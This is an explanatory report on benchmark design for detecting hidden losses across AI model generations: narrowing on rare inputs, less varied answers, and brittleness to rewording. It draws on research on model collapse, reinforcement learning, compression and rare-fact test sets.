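# Benchmarks for detecting narrowing and brittleness across AI model generations

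## What narrowing and brittleness mean, and why average scores miss them

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, usually publish scores on a set of standard tests, or benchmarks, with each new release. The new scores are usually higher than the old ones, but the new model may still do worse than its predecessor on unusual requests, give less varied answers to open questions, or fail when someone slightly rewords a question. Researchers suspect several causes, including model collapse, in which models degrade because they learn from the output of earlier models. Average scores can hide these losses, so finding them requires more detailed measurements.

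### Items, pass probabilities and lineages

A benchmark is a set of items, each a question or task with a fixed rule for scoring the answer, in the simplest case 1 for right and 0 for wrong. According to *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023), evaluators usually publish one or a few averages of these scores and rarely release the results for individual items.

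Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same model can get an item right on one attempt and wrong on the next. A single result is therefore less useful than the pass probability, the chance that a model answers an item correctly on one attempt, which evaluators estimate by asking repeatedly. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, put each of 2,000 multiple-choice questions to four small open models ten times, which gives an estimate in steps of 0.1. If the pass probability on an item drops from 0.9 in the old model to 0.6 in the new one, the new model is clearly worse at that item. Yet with one attempt each, the old model would be right and the new one wrong only 36% of the time (0.9 × 0.4).

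A generation is a released model that succeeds another from the same developer, and a version is a smaller update or a newly dated release of the same model. In Cacioli's two comparisons, Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 is a change of version, and Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 is a change of generation. A lineage is the ordered series of one developer's models, if possible within one size or price tier. The tier matters because comparing last year's cheap model with this year's most expensive one mixes the effect of a new generation with that of a bigger model.

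### Rare, difficult and unusual in form

People use "edge case" for inputs that are rare in use or in training data, inputs that are difficult, and inputs that are unusual in form. These properties often occur together, but an input can easily have one without the others.

Two tasks can be equally hard even though one is much rarer in text. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) used a simple cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet. A shift of 13, which internet forums commonly use to hide spoilers, is over 100 times more common in internet text than a shift of 12, though the two are equally hard to decode. GPT-4, a leading model of the time, decoded a sample sentence correctly with a shift of 13 but produced an unrelated sentence with a shift of 12. It also correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, which is the conversion from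 Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the wrong answer when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

But rare inputs are not always hard for a model. In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) wrote 184 vocabulary questions weighted heavily towards rare English words. Six Gemini models scored between 95.7% and 99.5%, and accuracy stayed flat as the words became rarer, though having five answer options probably helped. The same models did much worse on a familiar children's puzzle, saying what is missing from a picture. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 53.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 79.6%.

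A rare fact can also be easy to state. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, gives the example of the year a Chinese university's student hacking contest began, which was 2014. A model can't work out this date by reasoning, so it needs to have stored it. Failing this question differs from failing a long algebra problem, where the model has every fact it needs but makes a mistake along the way.

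Difficulty also depends on the model. Gemini 1.5 Flash found algebra puzzles in words slightly harder than the incomplete pictures, scoring 46.2% on the puzzles and 53.1% on the pictures. Its successor, 2.5 Flash, found the puzzles much easier, scoring 87.2% on them and still 53.1% on the pictures. A benchmark designer who labels items "difficult" therefore has to specify the model and decide on the label before comparing generations.

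A question can be unusual in form even when its subject is common and it is easy to answer, such as one about the capital of France that contains two typos and a stray row of quotation marks.

### Three ways to lose ground

Competence narrowing is a loss of competence on rare or difficult inputs. For example, an assistant might fill in ordinary tax returns more reliably than its predecessor did, but make new mistakes for a person who moved abroad mid-year. Most users would notice an improvement.

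Output narrowing is a loss of variety in answers to questions that have many valid answers. When only one answer is right, less variety is an improvement. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models to name a tree, up to eight times each, and 95% of the answers were "oak". Every one of those answers is correct, so an accuracy score would not reveal the narrowing. The 95% is pooled across models and mainly shows that they agree with one another. Parikh found mixed evidence on whether newer models have less range than their predecessors. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models moved closer to the common answers from release to release, but the latest Claude generation moved away from them, and no general trend remained after controlling for model tier.

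Brittleness is a change in a model's success when the input changes in a way that should not matter. For example, a user types "wich" for "which" and gets a wrong answer to a question that the model otherwise answers correctly. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) treats a change as one that should not matter if it leaves the expected answer the same and removes no information needed to reach it. Typos, extra spaces and paraphrases normally meet both conditions. Typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by about 2%. Some changes lowered a model's average performance by up to about 21%, though most drops were far smaller. If a model fails a question in every wording, the question is difficult for that model, and the failure is not evidence of brittleness.

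A model lineage can have any one of these problems without the others. A new model may handle typos well but know fewer obscure facts than its predecessor, or it may know more obscure facts but always answer "oak" when asked to name a tree.

### The arithmetic of masking

An average weights each group of items by its share of the test. Let rare inputs make up a share *r*, let the score on common inputs rise by *g* points, and let the score on rare inputs fall by *L* points. Then

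net change = (1 − *r*) × *g* − *r* × *L*.

If rare inputs make up 2% of a test, and a new model gains 1 point on common inputs but loses 20 points on rare ones, its published score rises by 0.98 − 0.40 = 0.58 points. On a test of 1,000 items, the new model gets about ten more of the 980 common items right and four fewer of the 20 rare ones. The score would fall only if the loss on rare inputs exceeded 49 points, because common inputs outnumber rare ones 49 to 1.

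If rare inputs made up half of the test, the average score would fall by 9.5 points between the same two models instead of rising. Neither average is the true one, and no single average shows both the gain on common inputs and the loss on rare ones. Burnell and colleagues make the same point with a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy overall. It misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women but only 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, so the same system would have scored higher on a test set made up only of light-skinned faces.

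The pattern is also well documented outside language models. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) reports performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets of patients. Often nobody had labelled those subsets, so even a careful test on fresh data could give misleadingly good results. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that industry leaderboards rarely break down scores by how common the subject matter is.

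The disparity ratio is a simple diagnostic that divides a group's share of all errors by its share of the data, so a value above 1 means the group has more than its share of errors. *Not All Irregularity Is Equal* (2026) applies it to two systems that inflect Japanese verbs. Both were right about 98% of the time, and their errors clustered in a few infrequent classes of verb. In the masking example, if accuracy rises from 90% to 91% on common inputs but falls from 70% to 50% on rare ones, the rare group's share of all errors rises from 5.8% to 10.2% and its disparity ratio from 2.9 to 5.1, while the average improves. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) propose a measure for a whole benchmark, based on how evenly a model's performance is spread over the benchmark's subdomains, and recommend publishing it beside accuracy.

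Neither measure assumes that losses are concentrated at the rare end, and they may not be. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) examined 11 methods of shrinking a finished model to make it cheaper to run, and found that models lost proportionally more common knowledge than rare knowledge, while their average scores again looked fine. The paper covered only three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and compressing a model is different from producing a new generation, but the result is a reason to measure both ends. Losses also need not follow any labelled group. Cacioli found that small average gains were the net result of many items improving and nearly as many getting worse.

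From here on, a subtle benchmark is one built to detect losses too small or too rare to move an average. Such a loss may still be large for the person who encounters it (20 points, for example). Including more rare items helps detect these losses, and each rare item can also be more informative than a common one. In *LongTail-Swap* (2025), a test of word knowledge, the gap between the best and worst models was up to 3.8 times larger on the rarest words than on the most frequent ones.

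Rare items still have to be hard enough that models make some errors. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated their earlier tests on o1, then OpenAI's new reasoning model. The gap between common and rare variants of a task had nearly vanished, but scores on both were close to the maximum, so they made the sorting task harder by using only words that begin with *i*. o1 was substantially better at sorting these words into alphabetical order, the common variant, than into reverse alphabetical order. At least for sorting, the gap still existed, but the original lists were too easy to reveal it.

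### Absolute and relative narrowing

Narrowing is absolute when the score on edge cases falls, and relative when it rises by less than the score on common inputs does. If the score on common inputs goes from 80% to 95% and the score on edge cases from 40% to 45%, the new model is better at both, but the gap has grown from 40 points to 50.

After absolute narrowing, users who depend on rare inputs have a reason to keep the old model, and the developer has a defect to locate. After relative narrowing, nobody has a reason to keep the old model, at least on accuracy, but the improvement in the headline score is a poor guide to improvement on rare inputs. In the example, errors fell from 20% to 5% on common inputs but only from 60% to 55% on rare ones, so a user who expected the same improvement on both would be disappointed. A claim that models are losing abilities requires evidence of absolute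 narrowing, because relative narrowing supports only the weaker claim that progress is uneven.

Relative narrowing also depends on the choice of scale. In epidemiology, as *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends* explains, a health gap between rich and poor can grow as a ratio while it shrinks as a difference, and reviews of the field typically recommend reporting both. (Epidemiologists call the difference "absolute" and the ratio "relative", but this report uses those words differently.) The same can happen with test scores, as the last row of these invented figures shows.

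| Case | Common inputs | Rare inputs | Difference in points | Rare score ÷ common score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute narrowing | 80 → 81 | 40 → 20 | 40 → 61 | 0.50 → 0.25 |
| Relative narrowing on both scales | 80 → 95 | 40 → 45 | 40 → 50 | 0.50 → 0.47 |
| Relative narrowing in points only | 80 → 90 | 40 → 48 | 40 → 42 | 0.50 → 0.53 |

Absolute narrowing does not have this weakness, since a score that falls has fallen on either scale.

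Published results are mixed. The Gemini figures resemble relative narrowing, except that the items differ in difficulty rather than rarity. From the first to the last of the six models, scores rose by 51 points on the algebra puzzles in words and by 26 on the incomplete pictures. With only 39 and 49 items, the uncertainty is large, and the 95% intervals for the first and last picture scores overlap slightly. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, shows the opposite pattern. Its average translation score for languages with few digital resources rose from 0.33 to 0.51, and the gap to well-resourced languages closed across successive releases. Such a gap tends to close anyway once scores for the well-resourced languages near the maximum, so the rise from 0.33 is stronger evidence than the closing gap. The M-GATE results do not suggest that new models generally neglect rare inputs.

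To detect a real loss, a benchmark designer has to choose correctly which items to include, how to vary them, how to measure the range of answers, how to keep scores on the same scale across generations, how to distinguish a change from chance, which test settings to hold fixed, and how many generations make a trend. A mistake in any of these choices can make the scores show a decline that never happened or hide one that did.

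## How a new generation could lose range

Researchers suspect that a new model may narrow because it learns from text that earlier models wrote, because post-training pushes it towards a few answers or methods, or because its developer shrank it to make it cheaper to run. The effect of each cause would appear first in a different measurement. The evidence comes from small models, simulations of successive models, and comparisons of one model before and after a training step. None of it shows that a deployed frontier generation is narrower than its predecessor.

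### Training on the output of earlier models

A language model learns from a finite sample of text, and a finite sample can miss rare things by chance. If an event has probability *p* on each draw, the chance that it is absent from *n* independent draws is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

The chance that a sample of 10,000 draws misses a 1-in-10,000 event is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%, even though the event turns up once per sample on average. An event ten times more common is missing from only about one such sample in 22,000, and an event ten times rarer is missing from 90% of them.

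Suppose each model reproduces the frequencies in its sample exactly, and each new model learns only from 10,000 draws from the previous one. Once an event is missing from a sample, its frequency is zero and it can't come back. An event that starts at 1 in 10,000 has a 37% chance of having vanished after one round, 53% after two and 84% after ten. An event that starts at 1 in 100 almost certainly survives all ten. The total share of rare events in the text stays the same on average, because the survivors become more common, so detecting this loss requires counting how many different rare events are left.

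In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) divide model collapse into two stages. In early collapse, a model starts to lose information about improbable events, the tails of the data. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies far less. They treat finite sampling as the main source of error. The other two sources are models too simple to represent the data and imperfect training procedures.

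Their best-known experiment used OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters, which is tiny by today's standards. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on a collection of Wikipedia text, had it write a continuation for every passage, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of OPT-125m on the continuations, for nine rounds. They tested the models on real text by measuring perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real text had cut perplexity from 115 to 34. It rose again by 20 to 28 points when later rounds used no original text, but the damage was minor when each round kept a random 10% of it. The later models wrote more text to which the first model assigned high probability, along with some passages it would never have produced. The team generated the continuations by searching for high-probability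 text, which is a weakness of the design because it favours common phrasing from the start.

Perplexity is an average, so it can't show whether rare words disappeared first. In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) measured what fraction of the starting text's words outside the 1,000 most frequent still appeared in the training text after several rounds. Some series of models were trained only on their predecessors' output, while others also got new human text in every round.

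| Model | Rounds | Rare words left, model output only | Rare words left, 30% fresh text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-counting model, trained on Darwin | 12 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Small neural network that writes letter by letter | 6 | 0.04 | 0.41 |
| OPT-125m | 10 | 0.59 | 0.81 |

For the word-counting models, sampling chance alone predicted the share of surviving rare words to within 0.03. Without fresh text, OPT-125m kept far more of them than chance predicted (0.59 against 0.33). According to Le, this is probably because every round restarted from the original pretrained model, which still contained the rare words.

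Developers usually filter machine-written text before they train on it, and the choice of filter can matter more than the number of rounds. When Le kept only the half of OPT-125m's samples to which the model assigned the highest probability, 5% of the rare words survived, compared with 57% when Le kept a random half. The model's writing also became repetitive, with 267 distinct three-word sequences per 1,000 words instead of 940. The same filter made almost no difference to the word-counting model, so the damage depends on how the model ranks text.

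Le also tested whether models answered correctly, which the survival of words in a training text doesn't show, by inventing 2,000 people who each lived in one of 50 cities. The training text mentioned the best-known 200 people hundreds of times each and the most obscure 1,000 about once each. When 30% of the text was fresh, later OPT-125m models named the right city for 19% of people, compared with 55% for models trained entirely on fresh text. Accuracy on the best-known people barely declined over ten rounds.

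Le then let people move house between rounds. When 40% of them moved each round, models that started again gave a former address for 8% of people, compared with 21% for models that continued from their predecessor's parameters. When nobody moved, the models that continued had been more accurate, at 65% compared with 19%.

If recursive training affected a real model lineage, later models would first make benchmark errors on rarely mentioned facts, while still answering correctly about common ones. They might also give out-of-date answers, which a benchmark designer can detect only by recording the old correct answer along with the new one.

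### Eight definitions of collapse

Researchers disagree about whether any of this threatens real models, partly because they use "model collapse" to mean different outcomes. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) read 28 papers and found eight definitions of the term. The table lists each definition with the sign of it that might appear in benchmark results.

| Definition of collapse | Likely sign in a benchmark |
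|---|---|
| Average error rises catastrophically | The headline score falls sharply |
| Average error rises at all, compared with training on real data alone | The headline score is slightly lower than it would have been |
| Average error grows without limit over successive rounds | The headline score keeps falling |
| Variance shrinks towards zero | The model gives fewer and fewer different answers |
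| More training data brings less improvement than before | Gains from one model to the next become smaller |
| Whole clusters of real data disappear or blend together | A type of answer goes missing |
| Rare real data disappears | The model fails on rare inputs and copes with common ones |
| Output appears that resembles nothing in the real data | New kinds of false or senseless answers appear |

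Competence narrowing on rare inputs corresponds to the disappearance of rare data, and output narrowing to shrinking variance or missing clusters.

The same result can count as collapse under one definition and not under another. In an earlier version of the OPT-125m experiment, perplexity rose at first and then settled between 12.5% and 50% above the first model's level. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that this was collapse only in the sense that the later models produced text unlike anything real, not in the sense of unlimited error, missing clusters or missing rare data. They also analyze a proof by Shumailov and colleagues about repeatedly fitting a bell curve to samples from the previous one. The spread shrinks to nothing and the distance from the original grows without limit, but the distance grows because the average drifts away at random, not because the spread shrinks.

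*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) defines collapse as the near-certainty that a single training history ends at least some fixed distance from the truth. It argues against averaging over many hypothetical histories, because a developer goes through only one. In *A Tale of Tails*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) study how machine-written data affects how much models gain from more training data, and report that models can also "un-learn" skills.

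### Replacing data or adding to it

The early experiments mostly discarded all old data after each round, which no developer does. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when new machine-written text is added to the old text instead. They trained series of language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. In each round they generated a new set of stories as large as the original, then either replaced the previous set with it or added it to all the earlier data.

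Error on test stories rose over successive rounds when the team replaced the data, but stayed level or fell when they added to it. Adding data also gives later models more to learn from, so the team ran a control in which each round used a larger set made up entirely of new machine-written stories. Error still rose, but more slowly.

A simplified mathematical model explains the difference. If new data replaces the old, each round adds the same amount of error, so the total after *n* rounds is proportional to *n*. If the data accumulates, round *i* adds error in proportion to 1/*i*², because the newest samples make up an ever smaller part of the whole. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, about 1.64. In the control, the contributions fall only as 1/*i*, and their sum grows without limit, though slowly.

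This result is about average error, which can stay within a limit even as a model loses rare material. Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw signs of this in a model that generates pictures of faces. Even with accumulating data, its pictures became less varied. They still differed in major ways such as gender, but the model no longer seemed to produce glasses and accessories. Its error also rose slowly, unlike that of the language models. Stories written at a kindergarten reading level may contain too few rare words for such a loss to be noticeable.

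Le also tested accumulation, in which the original book stays in the training text. Every rare word therefore remained in that text, but the word-counting model's perplexity on human text still rose by 30 to 40% over twelve rounds.

In *Position*, Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that catastrophic collapse is unlikely because developers keep their real data, collect more of it and filter it better. Even if developers replaced all their data with model output each round, the expected number of rounds before a simple model could produce only one output is proportional to the sample size multiplied by the data's entropy, a measure of how varied it is. At the scale of the internet, that would take trillions of models. But they do expect some real tail data to disappear, and say that nobody knows how much or how quickly. To their knowledge, nobody had worked out how accumulating data affects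 the forms of collapse that average error does not measure.

So the reassuring result and the worrying one are compatible, but the worrying one is what matters for a benchmark meant to detect subtle changes. Accumulating data also doesn't always prevent collapse. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard statistical assumptions, accumulation can prevent collapse even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero. It also constructs artificial cases, outside those assumptions, in which collapse happens arbitrarily quickly.

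Real practice probably lies between the two designs. In *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) infer from published descriptions of the Llama, GPT and Phi models that developers reuse some old data, add new text from the web, and train on a selection from the total. The new web text comes from many companies' models. In the paper's theory and experiments, models that learned from one another gained concepts missing from their own data but also became more alike on the tasks they shared. A lineage could therefore improve on some rare items while its answers become more like its competitors'. Comparisons within one lineage would not reveal this convergence, which is one possible explanation for the near-universal "oak" in Parikh's census.

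### Where repetitive answers begin

Initial training on text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns it into an assistant, typically with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then preference training on ranked answers, then reinforcement learning. Researchers often blame post-training, especially preference training, for the sameness of chatbots' answers.

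Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that the sameness begins earlier. They took four open models whose developers had published a copy from each training stage, and collected 50 answers from each copy to each of 100 open-ended questions. They then scored how similar in meaning the answers to each question were, with 1 for identical. After supervised fine-tuning alone, most questions already scored above 0.7, and the later stages added only a little. Nearly the same questions had the most uniform answers at every stage.

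That leaves open whether fine-tuning creates the sameness or exposes a preference that the base model already has. To find out, the team fine-tuned a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the test topics of time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. The model still developed a favourite image for every topic except hope. The team then added one metaphor on each topic to the training examples. When the added metaphor used the model's existing favourite, that image rose to between 48% and 92% of answers. The model did not adopt unlikely images, such as time as a sandwich, and about half of its answers about time still compared it to a river.

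Base models showed the same preferences without fine-tuning. When asked only to complete a metaphor about time, the Llama base model produced varied images, including a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the request, it compared time to a river in 87% of its answers, while OLMo 3 and Qwen3 compared time to a thief in 85% and 76% of theirs.

Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can amplify sameness but not introduce it. Their results support a slightly weaker claim, since the sandwich did take hold once the training set contained it five to seven times. They also tested only five topics, and fine-tuned only one base model on about a thousand examples, far fewer than developers use. A recent base model may also have been trained on a lot of chatbot output from the web. Fortier and colleagues suggest this may be why Qwen3 needed less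 prompting than the others. If so, some of the sameness in base models could come from earlier assistants.

Whatever its cause, this kind of narrowing would first appear as fewer different answers to open questions, with no change in accuracy. If Fortier and colleagues are right, a new base model could change the range of answers even if the developer keeps post-training the same, and more varied fine-tuning examples would do little to restore that range. Outside testers can rarely check either prediction on commercial models because they would need access to the base model.

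### Whether reinforcement learning narrows what a model can solve

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This works well for mathematics and programming, where a program can recognise a correct answer. Researchers disagree about whether the training also makes a model unable to solve some problems that its base model could occasionally solve.

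Researchers study this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If the pass probability on an item is *q* and the attempts are independent,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*.

Suppose one model has a 10% chance of solving each item in a test on any attempt. Its pass@1 is 10%, but its pass@32 is 1 − 0.9^32, or about 97%. A second model always solves the same 60% of the items and never solves the rest, so its score is 60% at any number of attempts. The second model scores far higher with one attempt per item, but the first overtakes it at nine.

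Which model is better depends on how it is used. The model at 60% is better for a person who asks a question once and relies on the answer, while the erratic one is better for a programmer who can run 32 candidate solutions through automatic tests.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern when they compared open models with and without such training. The trained models solved more problems when given few attempts, but their base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds, on tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart in 128 attempts. As training continued, the share of problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose, while the share solved at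 least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

A model with hundreds of attempts can guess the final answer to a mathematics problem, so the team read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school-level problems that each model could solve. Each model had solved 25 of these problems. The base model had used sound reasoning at least once on 24 of them, and the trained model on 23. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a solution has to pass a whole set of tests. The result therefore looks real for these models, though they were small and are from earlier generations.

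Work from 2026 mostly accepts the observation but disputes whether it is inevitable. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds the losses concentrated on problems that the base model rarely solves. Training can miss these rare successes just as a training text can miss rare events. If the model has a 1% chance of solving a problem and gets eight attempts, all eight fail 92% of the time (0.99^8), leaving no success to reinforce. Meanwhile, training on other problems continues to change the model. In a test with 3,000 problems, a standard training method lost some of these rare solutions, but they survived when the method kept the model close to its original behaviour on the problems at risk.

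*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) agrees that ordinary training learns nothing from a problem with no successful attempts, but argues that a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems, can take a model beyond its base. By its criterion, training has only redistributed probability among solutions the base model already had if pass@1 rises while pass@k at large *k* stays level or falls. The model's range has grown if previously unsolved problems become solvable within the same number of attempts.

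The starting model also matters. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) cites results in which this kind of training works less well on Llama models than on Qwen models. It also cites studies that emphasize an intermediate training stage before reinforcement learning. A finding from one model family may therefore not hold for another.

These comparisons all follow one model through its training, but a new generation often has a new base model too, which may make up for anything that reinforcement learning removes. Any net loss would first appear on items that the old model rarely solved, perhaps once in a hundred attempts. A benchmark with one attempt per item would show only the rise in pass@1, so testing for this loss requires many attempts per item from both models.

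### Compression and distillation

A smaller, cheaper successor may be a compressed version of a large model, or it may have been trained on a large model's answers. Compressed models can lose a larger share of common knowledge than of rare facts.

*The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* divided questions about facts into popular, middling and obscure, and calculated what fraction of its original accuracy a model kept in each group after compression. In an invented example, a model whose accuracy falls from 40% to 30% on popular facts has kept 75% of it, while one that falls from 10% to 9% on obscure facts has kept 90%. Under mild compression, such as storing the model's numbers in 4 bits each, the fractions were similar in all three groups. Under heavier compression, the model lost a larger fraction of its accuracy on popular facts than on obscure ones, though popular facts remained the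 most accurate group until the model broke down. The low starting score on obscure facts may explain part of this difference, since some of the correct answers there could be lucky guesses that compression doesn't affect.

The compressed models were often still confident when they wrongly answered questions that the original had answered correctly. A user would get little warning of the loss, and a benchmark that records only whether the model sounds unsure would miss it.

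A comparison in *Anchored Decoding* (2026) gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. When models wrote short biographies, one with 1.8 billion parameters was inaccurate about people at every level of fame. Llama 3.1 70B was more accurate overall but less reliable on obscure people than on well-known ones, so the gap between the two models was largest for well-known people. The models were also trained differently, so size may not be the only reason for the gap.

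Distillation, in which one model learns from another's output, carries the sampling risk of recursive training. If a fact appears in one of every 10,000 of the teacher's answers on average, a training set of 10,000 answers has a 37% chance of missing it. Le cites earlier work in which repeatedly distilling a model into copies of itself sometimes improved the copies but gradually simplified what they had learned. Yue and colleagues, however, found that distillation from a stronger teacher let a model solve problems that its base model could not. A distilled model can therefore have a wider range than its base model and still lack facts that its teacher can produce.

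None of these experiments compares a small commercial model with the one it replaced, so it is unknown whether small successors lose rare facts first.

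## Choosing rare and difficult test items

Different causes of narrowing would hurt performance on different items, so a benchmark designer needs edge cases from more than one source. Designers can look for rare facts, languages, requests and combinations of circumstances, ask experts for exceptions, or collect questions that models often fail. Choosing items by a model's failures can make performance appear to improve or decline when it hasn't changed, and it tends to select items with wrong answer keys.

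### Rare facts

A designer can find rare facts directly by counting the documents in a large body of training text that mention both parts of a fact, such as a band and its bassist. Kandpal and colleagues compared accuracy with such counts in 2023 and found that even large models struggled with facts that rarely appeared. But most developers don't disclose their training text, so designers usually need a substitute for these counts. PopQA, also from 2023, used the popularity of the person or thing in the question. *RPDR* (2026) calls a question long-tail if its subject appears less often than a chosen threshold. *TailNLG* (2026), a test of turning database entries into sentences, counts the statements about each subject in Wikidata, a structured database linked to Wikipedia. By that count, the Turkish cartoonist Doğan Güzel is rare and London is common.

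Page views are another substitute for how often a fact appears in training text. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) sampled 10,000 Wikipedia pages, turned suitable facts into questions, and compared facts from the least visited fifth of pages with those from the most visited fifth. One question in its benchmark, WikiProfile, is which bassist formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again (Bobby Paterson). Page views measure readers' interest, which is only roughly related to frequency in training text, and a popular page can also contain obscure facts.

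Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) instead searched web pages that a standard quality filter would remove from training data. For *Blind Men and the Elephant*, they looked in these pages for facts on which sources disagree, confirmed each account elsewhere, and wrote 1,094 questions. One question is about the birth dates that sources have reported for Mother Teresa. Most give 26 August 1910, but a poetry website gives 27 August, and a model has to mention both dates for full marks. Selecting rare items by page views would probably miss this one, because Mother Teresa is famous even though the second date is obscure.

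The benchmark ElephantBench also covers subjects that encyclopedias neglect. On average, models gave both accounts for 38.7% of questions about people, organisations and events, but for only 6.2% of questions about consumer products and services. A test drawn from Wikipedia would contain few product prices, so it would miss most of this weakness.

Tests for lost facts should ask for open answers, because a model may still recognise a fact that it can no longer produce. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), fine-tuning a model for a specialist field lowered its score on TriviaQA, a set of open general-knowledge questions, from 65% to 44%, while its scores on two multiple-choice tests stayed level or rose slightly. Those tests used different questions from TriviaQA, but Calderon and colleagues found a similar gap with the same facts. Most models did worse when an open question reversed the order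 in which Wikipedia gives a fact, for example by asking for the band instead of the bassist, but the reversed questions were no harder when the models had four options to choose from.

### Successive models on rare facts

ElephantBench allows some comparisons between successive models, though Pan and colleagues don't make them. In three cases, the successor gave both accounts less often than its predecessor.

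| Predecessor → successor | Both accounts (%) | One account (%) | No correct account, or an error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 → GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.2 → 45.0 | 47.2 → 52.2 | 2.7 → 2.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B → Qwen3.6-27B | 19.5 → 10.2 | 55.5 → 61.8 | 25.1 → 28.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B → Qwen3.6-35B | 21.0 → 17.0 | 55.9 → 59.3 | 23.0 → 23.7 |

The successors mostly gave one account where their predecessors gave two. They may have lost the rarer account, or they may still have it but give only one. GPT-5.6 Sol gave both accounts 14 points more often with reasoning on than with it off or at its lowest setting, so it had evidently stored some accounts that it didn't always mention. GPT-5.6 Sol also wrote the questions and judged the answers. If it favoured its own answers, the decline would look smaller than it was, but other biases are possible. The Qwen pairs are easier to interpret because the models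 in each pair have the same number of parameters.

WikiProfile shows both gains and losses between model generations. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as known if a model usually answers four questions about it correctly, two in each direction. With extra reasoning allowed, the share of known facts rose from 79.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 87.7% for Gemini 3 Pro, and from 64.8% to 86.1% between the corresponding Flash models, but it fell from 84.1% for GPT-5 to 75.9% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 also scored lower than GPT-5 without reasoning (57.0% against 61.8%), so a change in default reasoning length can't fully explain the drop. These figures cover all the facts, so they don't show whether the drop was larger for rare ones. Google employs most of the researchers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions and graded the answers. A grader built on GPT-5 agreed with Gemini's grades on 98.2% of a sample,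 so biased grading is unlikely, but the questions may still suit Gemini models.

A model that fails a question about a rare fact may still have the fact stored. Calderon and colleagues also gave models the Wikipedia passage leading up to each fact, without the answer, and asked them to supply the answer. Gemini 3 Pro could do this for 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Among the facts it could supply this way, it correctly answered ordinary questions about 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Reasoning raised these figures to 95.9% and 83.4%. Benchmark designers therefore need both forms of question to tell whether a new model has lost facts its predecessor had. If the new model does worse on the ordinary questions but equally well with the passages, it has probably stored the facts but can't easily retrieve them.

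### Languages, usage logs and unusual combinations

Designers can find under-represented languages by ranking languages by how much text is available, which can differ greatly from the number of speakers. Vanmassenhove (2025) notes in *Losing our Tail, Again* that Bengali has the seventh most speakers but was not among the 50 languages companies most often translated their products into. Native speakers should write the questions, because translated questions can contain errors and are usually still about the original country.

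Widely spoken languages also have rare forms. Vanmassenhove describes older translation systems that usually turned the English "president" into the masculine French *président*. In an experiment with repeated training, the feminine plural *présidentes* disappeared. A test item could ask for a French translation of a sentence about two presidents who are women. Such items can detect the loss of a grammatical form, but not the loss of facts about France. Dialects are harder to test because their speakers may disagree about the correct spelling or grammar, and a fixed answer key has to allow for that.

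A company that operates a chatbot can also search its usage logs. It groups similar requests, samples from the smallest groups, removes personal details, and has someone write an answer that a program or a person can check. For example, a user with an old British knitting pattern might ask how thick size 10 needles are in millimetres. The answer is 3.25, but a model that applies the more common American scale will answer 6. Logs contain problems that nobody on the test team would have imagined, but they miss requests from people who gave up on the product, and outside researchers can rarely see them.

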